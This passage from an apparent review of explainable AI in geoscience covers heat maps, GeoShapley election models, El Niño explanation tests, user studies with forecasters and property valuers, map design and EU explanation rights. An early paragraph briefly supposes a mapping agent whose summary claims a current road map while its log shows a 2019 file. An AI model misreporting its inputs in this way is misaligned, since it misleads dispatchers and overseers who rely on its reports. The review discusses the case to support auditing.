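Both sides are right about different uses. The relief worker needs a good argument for "Florida", and an auditor needs to know what the model relied on. The auditor could paint out the palms and run the model again. If the answer stays the same, the palms may still have mattered, because the pines and the stucco could be enough without them. Covering one of two volcanoes left the score unchanged in the earlier example for the same reason. The auditor therefore has to remove the clues in combination.

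The steps a mapping agent executes are better evidence. A mapping agent is a language model that writes and runs operations in mapping software. To count the buildings near a river that are at risk of flooding, it might draw a 500-metre zone along the river, overlay a flood map and count the buildings inside both the zone and the mapped flood area. Anyone can run the steps again and get the same number, so the steps fully account for it.

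The recorded steps don't explain why the agent took "near" to mean 500 metres. The language model made that choice, and the user can only test its effect by rerunning the steps with another distance, such as 300 metres or a kilometre. If one of the steps uses a neural network to find buildings in a satellite image, the record shows only the network's output, and the user still needs a heat map or a concept test to explain it.

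*Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* describes a hypothetical agent whose outdated map leads it to send flood rescuers along roads that no longer exist. The review proposes that such systems keep auditable records, but finds that most proposals of this kind are still untested in the field and that detailed logs can conflict with privacy. If the log recorded the source and date of every map layer, a dispatcher could find the outdated map. If the agent's summary lists this year's road map but the log lists a file from 2019, the dispatcher should trust the log and treat the summary as false.

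## What explanations have contributed to scientific findings

Researchers have used explanations to find faults in a model, recover known relationships, suggest new hypotheses and test them. Each use requires different evidence:

| Contribution | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Finding a fault in the model | Changing the suspect input changes the predictions, and a repaired model does well on fresh data |
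| Recovering a known relationship | Earlier studies established the relationship by other means, and the explanation could have contradicted them |
| Suggesting a new hypothesis | The pattern is new, persists after retraining and with other explanation methods, and is specific enough to test |
| Confirming a hypothesis | An experiment on the phenomenon itself, or new observations of it |

Published studies don't always make clear which of these they claim. Song, Biljecki and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAI*, sort 11 studies by how each produced its explanation, for example through the model's design or an analysis after training. They also call for more checks of predictions against ground observations, but such checks test the model's accuracy, not the explanation.

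### Faults in the model

Explanations can reveal faults that ordinary accuracy tests miss. Test data often contain the same misleading cues as the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Distance to roads was one such cue in South Tyrol.

*Seeing Why* (2026) describes a test of a suspected fault in a classifier of ordinary photographs. Heat maps showed the evidence for "leopard" along the top edge of the picture. The top row of the leopard pictures was dark, with an average brightness of 54 in the training data, compared with 168 for the other classes. When the researchers blanked the borders of the pictures, accuracy on leopards fell to 10 per cent and overall accuracy fell from 62 to 47 per cent.

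Leopards alone probably don't account for the overall drop, since they made up only four of 100 validation pictures. The classifier may have used the borders of other pictures too, or the blanked pictures may have looked unlike anything in its training data. The researchers found the dark edge in the test pictures and then trimmed those same pictures, so they had no untouched data for checking the repaired classifier.

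Beker and colleagues' detector of volcanic ground movement, which they retrained after heat maps revealed gaps in its training data, is a geospatial example.

### The 2020 US presidential vote

Li modelled the Democratic share of the two-party vote in 3,108 counties in the 2020 US presidential election and recovered a familiar regional pattern. XGBoost was the most accurate of the machine-learning models his software tried, and he explained it with GeoShapley. He used the 500 retrained models mentioned earlier to estimate uncertainty and fitted MGWR to the same data for comparison.

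On average, the shares of Black residents and of residents with a degree contributed most to the predictions, followed by location and population density. The two models produced similar maps of the location effect. With the other variables held constant, counties in the South leaned Republican, while those in the Pacific West, Midwest and Northeast leaned Democratic. The coefficient maps for the three most important variables also looked alike. In the Dakotas, for example, both showed a weak or insignificant association between degrees and the Democratic vote. Li compared the maps by eye, so it is hard to say how closely they agreed.

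Both models had an $R^2$ of 0.933, but the two values are not comparable. Li measured XGBoost's by five-fold cross-validation, so each prediction was for a county outside that model's training data. He measured MGWR's on the same counties he had used to fit it, which favours MGWR because a flexible model can score well partly by fitting noise. XGBoost's score may also be slightly too high, because Li used five-fold cross-validation to tune the model too. If the folds were random, most of a county's neighbours were in the training data, which could also raise the score. A fair comparison would hold out the same blocks of counties for both models.

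GeoShapley also found curved relationships that MGWR cannot represent. As the share of Black residents rose, the predicted Democratic share increased slowly at first, then faster, and then levelled off. The share of residents with a degree had a similar S-shaped effect. Some levelling off is inevitable because a vote share can't exceed 100 per cent. Li relates the curves to the politics of educated and racially diverse populations, but county data do not show how individuals voted.

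The curves also make the coefficient maps harder to interpret. Both maps showed little or no association between the share of Black residents and the vote in Arizona, New Mexico and Colorado, where that share is small. An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at low values, so a straight line fitted there would be nearly flat even if the relationship were the same across the country. Li's GeoShapley slopes would have the same problem, because he calculated them from the constant and location-dependent parts of each attribution together. But the curve can't explain the whole pattern, since the association was strong in other parts of the Mountain West that also have few Black residents. The location-dependent part alone is better evidence of differences between places, and it was smaller than the constant part for every variable.

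### Known patterns in climate and cartography

Explanations in several climate studies have highlighted regions already known to matter. In *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (2019), a network used maps of sea surface temperature to predict whether a place on the west coast of North America would be warmer or colder than usual one to three months later. LRP heat maps and a second method, which searches for the input that the network responds to most strongly, both highlighted the tropical Pacific and the North Pacific. Earlier studies had linked both regions to temperatures on that coast. The heat maps could have highlighted only the Atlantic, so their agreement with earlier work is some evidence that the network had learned a sensible signal.

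*Testing the Reliability of Interpretable Neural Networks in Geoscience* (2019) is a weaker test. Its network identified phases of the Madden–Julian oscillation, and the averaged heat maps resembled a standard index of the oscillation, including the oscillation's north-eastward turn in the northern summer. But scientists define the phases using indices calculated from similar weather maps, so an accurate network was likely to rely on much the same structure.

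In 2025, the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that networks trained to study El Niño were especially sensitive to temperatures in the central equatorial and far western Pacific, both known feedback regions. Observations and climate simulations showed a similar warming pattern there, although they seem to differ over the tropical Pacific as a whole. The researchers also used the networks to narrow the range of projections for El Niño variability this century by 54 per cent. The networks' sensitivity to known feedback regions makes them more credible, but doesn't show that the true value lies within the narrower range.

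Cartographers used integrated gradients to explain a neural network that simplifies buildings on maps. The network had learned from maps of Stuttgart to convert buildings from a scale of 1:5,000 to 1:10,000, which involves removing small projections and merging neighbouring buildings. In 95 of 100 randomly chosen pieces of map, pixels on the outline of a building had significantly larger attributions than pixels inside it. In the other five, the building needed no change. The researchers compared the network's emphasis on outlines with the way people draw a shape's outline before filling it in.

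The evidence is weaker than the count of 95 suggests. The significance test treats pixels as independent, but neighbouring pixels tend to have similar attributions. An untrained network that responds to edges might also emphasise outlines. The researchers could check this by replacing the trained weights with random numbers.

They also recommended a new accuracy score that compares only outlines. Suppose a building of 20 by 20 pixels has a courtyard of 4 by 4, and the network fills in the courtyard. The usual score divides the area that the correct and predicted buildings share by the area they cover together, which gives $384/400=0.96$. Comparing only the outlines gives $76/96=0.79$, which makes the mistake much more visible. This is a useful improvement, but comparing the network's output with the correct map would have revealed filled courtyards without any attributions.

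### New hypotheses

An unfamiliar feature in a heat map may be a discovery or an error. In *Subseasonal Forecasts of Opportunity Identified by an Explainable Neural Network*, Mayer and Barnes (2021) trained a network to predict the circulation over the North Atlantic 22 days ahead from conditions in the tropics. They focused on the network's most confident predictions because these were more often correct. LRP highlighted tropical regions already known to influence weather further north, along with what the researchers called a "potential new pattern". The slides *ML for improved Earth System Understanding* (Mayer, 2025) still show a question mark beside the pattern.

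*Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2020) states that such heat maps do not account for causation and recommends that a scientist investigate the mechanism. For the North Atlantic pattern, that might mean checking whether unusual heating in the highlighted region sends out an atmospheric wave that reaches the Atlantic in about three weeks.

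A pattern found with one explanation method should also appear with a second. Bommer and colleagues compared heat maps for 2068 from two methods and found that they differed over the North Atlantic, so a hypothesis about that region would have depended on the choice of method.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the use of explainable AI for susceptibility modeling*, mapped SHAP values for the whole of China. Their deep neural network predicted hazards ranging from debris flows to flash floods, with an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86 in ten-fold cross-validation. The maps show how each predictor affected the prediction for each mapping unit. They can help researchers choose where to send a geologist, such as a valley where a predictor has an unexpected effect. The AUC does not show that the predictors cause the hazards, since the biased model in South Tyrol scored 0.87.

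### A hypothesis tested in a simulator

Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, tested an explanation on the system their network had learned to predict. That system was the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified physical simulation of the tropical Pacific Ocean and the air above it. They trained networks on 10,000 simulated years to forecast temperatures in the eastern equatorial Pacific, and the forecasts had an $R^2$ above 0.95 at ten months ahead.

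They wanted to push the simulated ocean in the direction identified by the explanation, but ordinary attributions do not supply a direction. Take the model $f=x_1-x_2$, with $x_1=1$, $x_2=-1$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives each input an attribution of +1, which correctly divides the output of 2. But increasing both inputs by the same amount doesn't change the output. The gradient, (1, −1), is the right direction here, but in a complex network it can be noisy and differ sharply between similar inputs. Hui and colleagues therefore combined the gradients for all the training data:

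$$M=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla f(z_j)\,\nabla f(z_j)^{T},\qquad e(x)=\frac{M^{1/2}(x-\mu)}{\lVert M^{1/2}(x-\mu)\rVert}$$

Here $z_j$ are the training inputs, $x$ is the state to explain and $\mu$ is the average state. The matrix $M$ records which directions generally matter to the network, and multiplying its square root by $x-\mu$ picks out those present in $x$. In the two-input example, the result correctly points in the direction (1, −1).

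The explanation for a forecast of an extreme El Niño ten months ahead highlighted the thermocline, the boundary between warm surface water and cold deep water. It was deeper than usual along the equator and shallower than usual in the south-eastern Pacific. The deeper equatorial thermocline fits an established theory in which warm water builds up along the equator before an El Niño. The simplest version of that theory does not include the south-eastern pattern, which Hui and colleagues treat as a hypothesis that may apply only to the simulator.

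They then took ten ordinary starting states, nudged the simulator towards the pattern for three months, and let it run freely for ten more months. Nine runs ended between 4.33 and 4.59 °C above the simulator's normal temperature, close to the 4.45 °C of the original event, and the tenth reached 3.16 °C. For the opposite phase, La Niña, all nine completed runs ended between 1.46 and 1.86 °C below normal, compared with 2.14 °C in the original event.

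This confirms that nudging the simulator towards the pattern can cause a simulated extreme event. The test could have failed, since directions from integrated gradients and a version of SHAP worked less consistently. The same simulator supplied both the training data and the experiment, so this was not a test on the real ocean. A much simpler method, nudging towards the average state before the strongest 10 per cent of events, changed the temperature in the intended direction in every run. For La Niña, it was about as effective as nudging towards the explanation's pattern, but for El Niño the explanation's pattern produced more warming.

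The experiment also did not test the south-eastern part separately. The software searched for the least unusual nudges that would make the ocean match the pattern closely enough. Such nudges also change whatever normally accompanies the pattern. Suppose only the equatorial thermocline mattered, but an explanation included only the south-eastern one. If the two have equal variances and a correlation of −0.8, the least unusual way to lower the south-eastern value by 2 units also raises the equatorial value by 1.6. That might lead to an El Niño, which would seem to confirm the wrong pattern. To test the south-eastern part, the researchers would have to change it while keeping the equator fixed.

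None of the other studies above used new observations or an experiment to confirm a hypothesis that came from an explanation. A first test of the south-eastern Pacific hypothesis could use past ocean measurements to see whether adding that region improves El Niño forecasts that already include warm water along the equator.

### The argument for transparent models

Some researchers think scientists should fit transparent models instead of explaining opaque ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. She argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user may not know which cases those are. She also disputes, especially for tables whose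 columns have a clear meaning, that transparent models are usually less accurate.

Rudin's first argument applies most directly to LIME and other surrogates. Shapley values always add up to the prediction, but they can still mislead. For example, GeoShapley attributed an interaction between a garage and a garden to location, even though the model didn't use location.

In geography, the transparent alternative is often MGWR. Its coefficients are the model, so no separate explanation step can misrepresent it, and statistical theory provides tests for the coefficients. Li prefers such models when the data fit their assumptions and the analyst needs formal inference. He considers voting a suitable case because researchers expect it to depend on spatial context. But MGWR is transparent only up to a point, since the election model has an intercept and seven coefficients for each of 3,108 counties.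 Analysts read these almost 25,000 numbers as maps.

The usual objection to transparent spatial models is that they assume a form that the world may not follow. MGWR fits linear relationships within each neighbourhood, while the effects in the election model were curved. The synthetic climate benchmark of Mamalakis and colleagues supports this objection, since attributions from a transparent linear regression were much less accurate than those for a neural network.

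Wang and colleagues write that traditional statistical tools usually sacrifice performance for clarity. That may be true of hazards in China, but showing it requires testing a good transparent model on the same folds. The election study does not show it either, because its two $R^2$ values are not comparable.

The case for opaque models is stronger when the input is an image. Cartographers spent decades writing explicit rules for simplifying maps and found it difficult to put their own knowledge in that form. A regression with a coefficient for every pixel would be transparent, but it could not merge two buildings into one on a simplified map.

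Sometimes researchers can make only the important part of a network transparent. Mayer describes a 2024 study, done with Chapman and Manriquez, that predicted the circulation over the North Pacific by adding the outputs of two small networks. One network used information about El Niño and the other used information about the Madden–Julian oscillation. If the El Niño network outputs scores of 2.5 for "high pressure" and 0.5 for "low pressure", and the other network outputs 0.5 for each, the totals are 3 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The whole difference between the totals comes from the El Niño network.

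In a simulated climate, the El Niño network contributed to correct predictions more often after about two weeks. When El Niño was neutral, the researchers found three states of the Madden–Julian oscillation that made the weather more predictable, which is a new hypothesis to test in observations. Researchers can separate the two networks' contributions without a heat map, but the inner workings of each network are still opaque. The design also works only if researchers know in advance which influences they want to compare.

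For tabular data such as the election data, an opaque model can help an analyst choose a transparent one. MGWR alone recovered the regional pattern, but GeoShapley showed that straight lines fit some variables poorly. An analyst could now fit an additive model with a separate curve for each variable and a location effect. Testing this model on the 2024 election would show whether the S-shaped curves hold beyond the original data.

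## Explanations in planning, forecasting and public decisions

Scientists, forecasters and residents need different things from an explanation. A scientist can spend months checking whether it is right, while a forecaster who has to issue a storm warning has minutes. A resident may have only a letter announcing a decision.

### What each audience needs

Planners choose between actions, so they want to know what would happen after each one. But changing a model's inputs shows only how its prediction would change, as with the earlier question of moving the road beside the slope.

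Forecasters mostly want to know when to trust a model. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) reports on a year of meetings between the developers of a rainfall interface and South Korea's meteorological research institute. The forecasters wanted to know the model's systematic errors for each type of rainfall and how reliable a forecast was at a particular place. They also wanted to see early signs of a developing storm so that they could watch those locations more closely, which is the only one of these requests that attributions help with.

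Property valuers have to justify their figures to banks or clients. They usually start from "comparables", similar properties with known prices, and adjust those prices for differences such as floor area. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) interviewed five property professionals for *Comparables XAI*. All five were willing to try AI tools, but one would not trust a prediction without an explanation. Another wanted comparables and adjustments because valuers could check them quickly.

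Residents want to know whether a decision about them is right and how to challenge it, so they need to know what data the model used and what data it lacked. *Unbox Responsible GeoAI* gives the example of flood maps based on rescue requests from social media, which favour younger, wealthier and better-connected people. An attribution could show that a street got low priority because few requests came from it, but not that elderly residents there needed help and had not posted anything.

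### Liking, understanding, trusting and deciding

Studies often treat a good result on one of four outcomes as evidence for the others:

- Liking: users say that an explanation is clear or helpful.
- Understanding: users can correctly predict what the model will do when an input changes.
- Trusting to the right degree: users rely on the model where it is accurate and doubt it where it is not.
- Deciding better: users' decisions turn out better than they would have without the explanation.

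More trust in a model does not always lead to better decisions. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 streets will flood and is right about 80 of them. A user who accepts every prediction is right about the same 80. A second user accepts 75 of the correct predictions and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones, and so is right about 90. The second user accepted only 80 predictions, so a study that measured trust by counting acceptances would score the first user higher, even though the second made better decisions.

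These outcomes differed even in a very small study. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that puts SHAP and LIME attributions next to rules extracted from the same random forest. The forest predicted whether ice in clouds appeared in a weather model, in observations, or in both. Two visualisation experts and one expert in meteorological data tried the display for one session each. All three said they could identify the features driving the predictions, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction". The other two were unsure. The experts also thought the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but the researchers did not test this.

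### What weather forecasters said

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters. Each reviewed one of two experimental products, a random forest that predicted large hail or a neural network that predicted storm type. The forecasters rated their product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, read six pieces of information about it, and rated it again.

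The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9. Fourteen of the 16 forecasters trusted the product more after seeing verification data, which compare past forecasts with what happened. Eleven trusted it more after reading about the developers, partly because the team included operational forecasters.

Forecasters also reacted in opposite ways to the same fact. The developers had trained the storm-type network on output from one weather model and applied it to output from another. Of the nine forecasters who learned this, four trusted the network more, two trusted it less, and three did not change their minds.

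Before the interviews, the forecasters rated 20 features of forecasting tools. At least half considered it essential to know how a tool verifies and when it fails, and to compare its output with observations. Fewer than half considered rankings of input variables essential, and the same was true of attribution heat maps. But they were rating the idea of a heat map and might have answered differently after using one.

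*Unbox Responsible GeoAI* calls for explanations that support decisions in time-critical disaster response. The interviews suggest that much of the explaining has to happen before an event. One forecaster wanted training before the storm season on how the model derived its probabilities, rather than an explanation on the day of a severe event. Another noticed that the network had predicted a rotating storm in an unexpected place and wanted to check the inputs. An explanation of that prediction could have helped on the day by showing the forecaster which inputs to check.

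The study shows that information can raise trust, but not that the forecasters trusted the products to the right degree. To test that, the researchers could have included a product with a poor record and checked whether its ratings fell.

In *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) combined these interviews with 13 others about coastal fog. They randomly chose which forecasters would hear the products described as AI. The label did not hurt the products' reputation and made some forecasters more enthusiastic. Others cared little about how a product worked as long as it verified well and helped them do their job.

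Conservation scientists had similar priorities in a survey reported in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026). Ten of them chose what would matter most for trusting a model's output in a publication or policy recommendation. Five chose a clear display of where the model is confident or uncertain, three chose accuracy on benchmarks, one chose agreement with existing knowledge, and only one chose an explanation of the model's reasoning. Some also worried about losing the link between a pattern and the ecological process behind it, which an explanation of the model alone cannot restore.

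These studies recorded opinions, but forecasting is also a good field for measuring decisions, because forecasts can soon be checked against the weather. Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report on a 2022 forecasting experiment with AI guidance on tornadoes, hail and severe wind. To measure the value of explanations in such a setting, researchers would have to give two groups the same AI guidance and show explanations to only one. If the other group had no AI guidance, any improvement could come from the predictions instead of the explanations.

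### An experiment with house prices

Zhang and colleagues measured how well people estimated prices. Their method, trace adjustment, starts from a comparable house and changes its attributes step by step until they match those of the house being valued. At each step, it estimates how the AI model's predicted price would change.

In an example from their interface, the comparable sold for $600,000:

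| Change to the comparable | Adjustment | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | about $526,000 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | about $570,700 |

A second comparable has an adjusted price of $662,300. The interface weights the two by their similarity to the house, at 46 and 54 per cent, which gives an estimate of $620,200.

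The last step in the table should make a valuer suspicious, because it adds $44,800 for being about 80 metres closer to downtown. Showing each step makes this oddity easy to notice. But the trace is an approximation. The AI model's predictions for the comparable and the house differ by $49,800, while the adjustments add up to only −$29,200. The odd step could therefore come from the AI model or from the trace.

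In the main experiment, 330 people recruited online estimated either house prices or salaries. Each saw comparables either alone or with a linear regression, one-step linear adjustments, or traces. For each case, participants gave a range they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value.

The researchers measured the width of the range and the distance from its midpoint to the true value. They also combined accuracy and confidence in one score. It treats the range from $a$ to $b$ as the middle 90 per cent of a bell curve and reads off the height of the curve at the true value $y$:

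$$p(y)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad m=\frac{a+b}{2},\quad \sigma=\frac{b-a}{3.29}$$

For a house worth $500,000, with all amounts in thousands of dollars, three possible answers would score as follows:

| Range | Midpoint error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 to 600 | 0 | 0.0066 |
| 450 to 550 | 0 | 0.0131 |
| 540 to 580 | 60 | Almost 0 |

A narrow range earns a higher score only if it is in the right place. Participants who saw traces had smaller errors, narrower ranges and higher scores than those who saw the other displays.

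This advantage would not have shown up in participants' ratings. They rated the four displays about equally easy to use, and the paper's text reports no significant differences in helpfulness. Its summary table lists traces as more helpful, but the p-value was 0.04, above the study's significance threshold of 0.005.

The experiment has two important limits. Every group saw comparables, so the results show which of the four explanations worked best but not whether any of them was better than a prediction alone. The displays also suggested different prices, and in a separate test without participants, the prices from traces were the closest to the true values. Participants who saw traces could therefore have done better by copying a more accurate price, and one participant in an earlier pilot study described following the suggested price. Comparing each participant's error with the error of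 the price on the screen would show whether the explanation helped beyond suggesting a price.

The professionals interviewed liked the small steps, which resemble their normal work, but they did not appraise any houses for the study. One objected that the intermediate houses do not exist and have no market price, so relying on them could add uncertainty.

### Edited streets

*From Pixels to Policy* (Elgendy and Mall, 2026) comes closer to answering the planner's question. Its system, VIDA-GEO, takes a street or aerial image and a goal, such as making the place look livelier. It proposes a change, edits the image to show it, and scores the edited image with an existing model. Elgendy and Mall suggest that an image editor and a scoring model can together act as a rough substitute for a detailed city simulation.

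Seven graduate students and five people with expertise in urban planning and policy compared its images with those of two other methods, DIFFusion and LANCE. They saw two edited images at a time and chose the one that better matched the goal, the more realistic one, and the one more feasible in urban planning. These are the shares of choices in favour of VIDA-GEO:

| Question | Students, against DIFFusion | Planning experts, against DIFFusion | Students, against LANCE | Planning experts, against LANCE |
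|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better match to the goal | 58.6% | 61.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| More realistic | 95.7% | 94.7% | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| More feasible | 87.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 79.3% |

The participants judged edited images and made no planning decisions. Each percentage for the experts comes from 150 choices made by only five people, so it is less certain than it looks. The experts also judged feasibility without information on budgets or zoning rules, and the system does not fully account for these either.

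The study also shows that a model's score can be misleading. The scoring models gave VIDA-GEO's images higher scores than DIFFusion's in only 10 per cent of cases, whereas the experts preferred them in 61.3 per cent. DIFFusion's edits raised the greenery score by 30.1 points on average, compared with 6.3 for VIDA-GEO, but in one aerial image it had mainly made the green colours stronger. In a street image, it removed a traffic light. A planner who relied on the scores alone would often choose the wrong image. Even when an image is realistic, a high safety score shows only that the model predicts people will find the street safer.

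### Which studies measured decisions

| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cains and colleagues | 16 forecasters | Ratings of trustworthiness and the reasons for them | No |
| Wirz and colleagues | 29 forecasters | Opinions about AI | No |
| Young and colleagues | 11 conservation scientists | Needs and preferences | No |
| Kathirgamanathan and colleagues | 3 experts | Self-rated understanding and trust | No |
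| Elgendy and Mall | 7 students, 5 planning experts | Choices between edited images | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, experiment | 330 lay people | Errors, ranges and ratings | Yes, for estimates |
| Zhang and colleagues, interviews | 5 property professionals | Opinions | No |

The only study in the table that measured the quality of decisions used lay people, so its results may not apply to professionals, who can draw on their own knowledge of the market.

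In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared 37 user studies from outside geography and found contradictory results on over-reliance, in which people follow an AI system's advice even when it is wrong. Explanations made users more confident in some systems and more doubtful in others. In *(Re) Conceptualizing trustworthy AI*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025) argue that developers cannot fully guarantee trust or build it entirely into a system.

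### How maps persuade

A map can make an explanation look more certain than it is. Nine of the 11 conservation scientists in Young and colleagues' survey checked model outputs partly by judging whether the spatial pattern made ecological or geographical sense. This check can reveal gross errors, but the model that predicted soil carbon from portraits also produced an accurate map, for reasons unrelated to soil.

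The colour scale can give a false impression of how much each variable matters. Suppose the attributions for tree cover range from −20 to +20 cases of illness, and those for income from −0.4 to +0.4. If the software fits the colour scale to each map separately, the darkest red means 20 cases on one map and 0.4 on the other, and a reader may conclude that the two variables matter equally. Using the same scale for both would leave the income map almost blank, correctly showing that income contributes much less to the model's predictions.

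Dividing the values into classes can also mislead, because the map can show a sharp border between districts with nearly identical values. With a boundary at 5, districts with attributions of 4.9 and 5.1 have different colours, while districts with 5.1 and 9.9 may have the same one.

Smoothing has the opposite effect. If two weather stations 10 kilometres apart have attributions of +10 and −10, a smoothed map shows a gradual change with zero in the middle. Nobody calculated an attribution for that point, and a hill there could make the true value very different. Cains and colleagues included smooth output in their survey because raw AI forecasts can look noisy, and fewer than half of the forecasters considered it essential.

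Most maps also leave out uncertainty. A county with an attribution of 3 ± 1 has the same colour as one with 3 ± 8, although the sign is unclear in the second county. Li greyed out counties with uncertain attributions on his election map. This prevents readers from overinterpreting those values, but some may take grey to mean that location has no effect there. A label such as "direction unclear" would reduce that risk.

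Extra symbols can confuse readers too. The XALIGN display shows attributions as colours and adds squares whose size indicates how many of the forest's rules use a feature. The minimum height of a cloud event had large squares but mostly pale colours, because many rules used it but it usually didn't push predictions strongly towards one class. A reader who noticed the squares first could overestimate the feature's effect. The meteorological expert found the link between rules and attributions harder to understand than the two visualisation experts did.

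None of the user studies above tested how people read a map of attributions. A simple experiment could show several groups the same attributions with different colour scales, amounts of smoothing and displays of uncertainty. Participants would say where a variable raises the prediction, where its effect is largest and where they cannot tell. Each question has a correct answer, so the experiment would measure understanding and not just preference.

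### Legal duties to explain

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

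The list names few geospatial models, but it includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits, set prices for life and health insurance, or dispatch emergency services. A credit model that uses an applicant's postcode could fall under Article 86, as could a system that ranks emergency calls partly by location. Landslide maps, weather warnings and home insurance are not listed. Crime forecasts for small areas, like the model for Hull, are probably outside the list too, because they rate places instead of individuals. Article 86 also excludes systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and water supply, although the Act treats these as high-risk.

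Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for listed high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. The delay would cover the parts of the Act that define these systems and set most of the duties for them, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Anyone who wants to use the right would therefore need to check the current text of the Act, and may need legal advice on whether it already applies.

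An attribution alone would probably not be enough. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant whose credit score is 580. The average score is 640, and the attributions are −40 for location, −35 for debt and +15 for income. The attributions explain the score but omit the lender's minimum of 600, whether an employee could have made an exception, and where the information about the location came from.

The choice of reference data can hide a reason for the refusal. If the lender compares the applicant only with people in the same district, location gets an attribution of zero because everyone in the reference data has the same location. The score and the refusal are unchanged, but the district no longer appears in the explanation. A meaningful explanation would therefore have to state which people the applicant was compared with.

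EU data protection law can also require an explanation when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court said that providing a complex formula was not enough, but that it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. The applicant above, for example, could be told how much less debt they would have needed for the score to reach 600.

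Other rules on explainability may follow. *WP-MIP* (2026), a project that compares AI and physical weather models, reports that such requirements are beginning to appear in operational forecasting.

The owner of the house below the unstable slope may have to rely on different laws. In many countries, authorities must give reasons for decisions such as refusing a building permit, whether or not they used AI. An attribution of 0.25 for closeness to the road would be a poor reason on its own. The owner could reasonably ask to see the landslide records behind the model.
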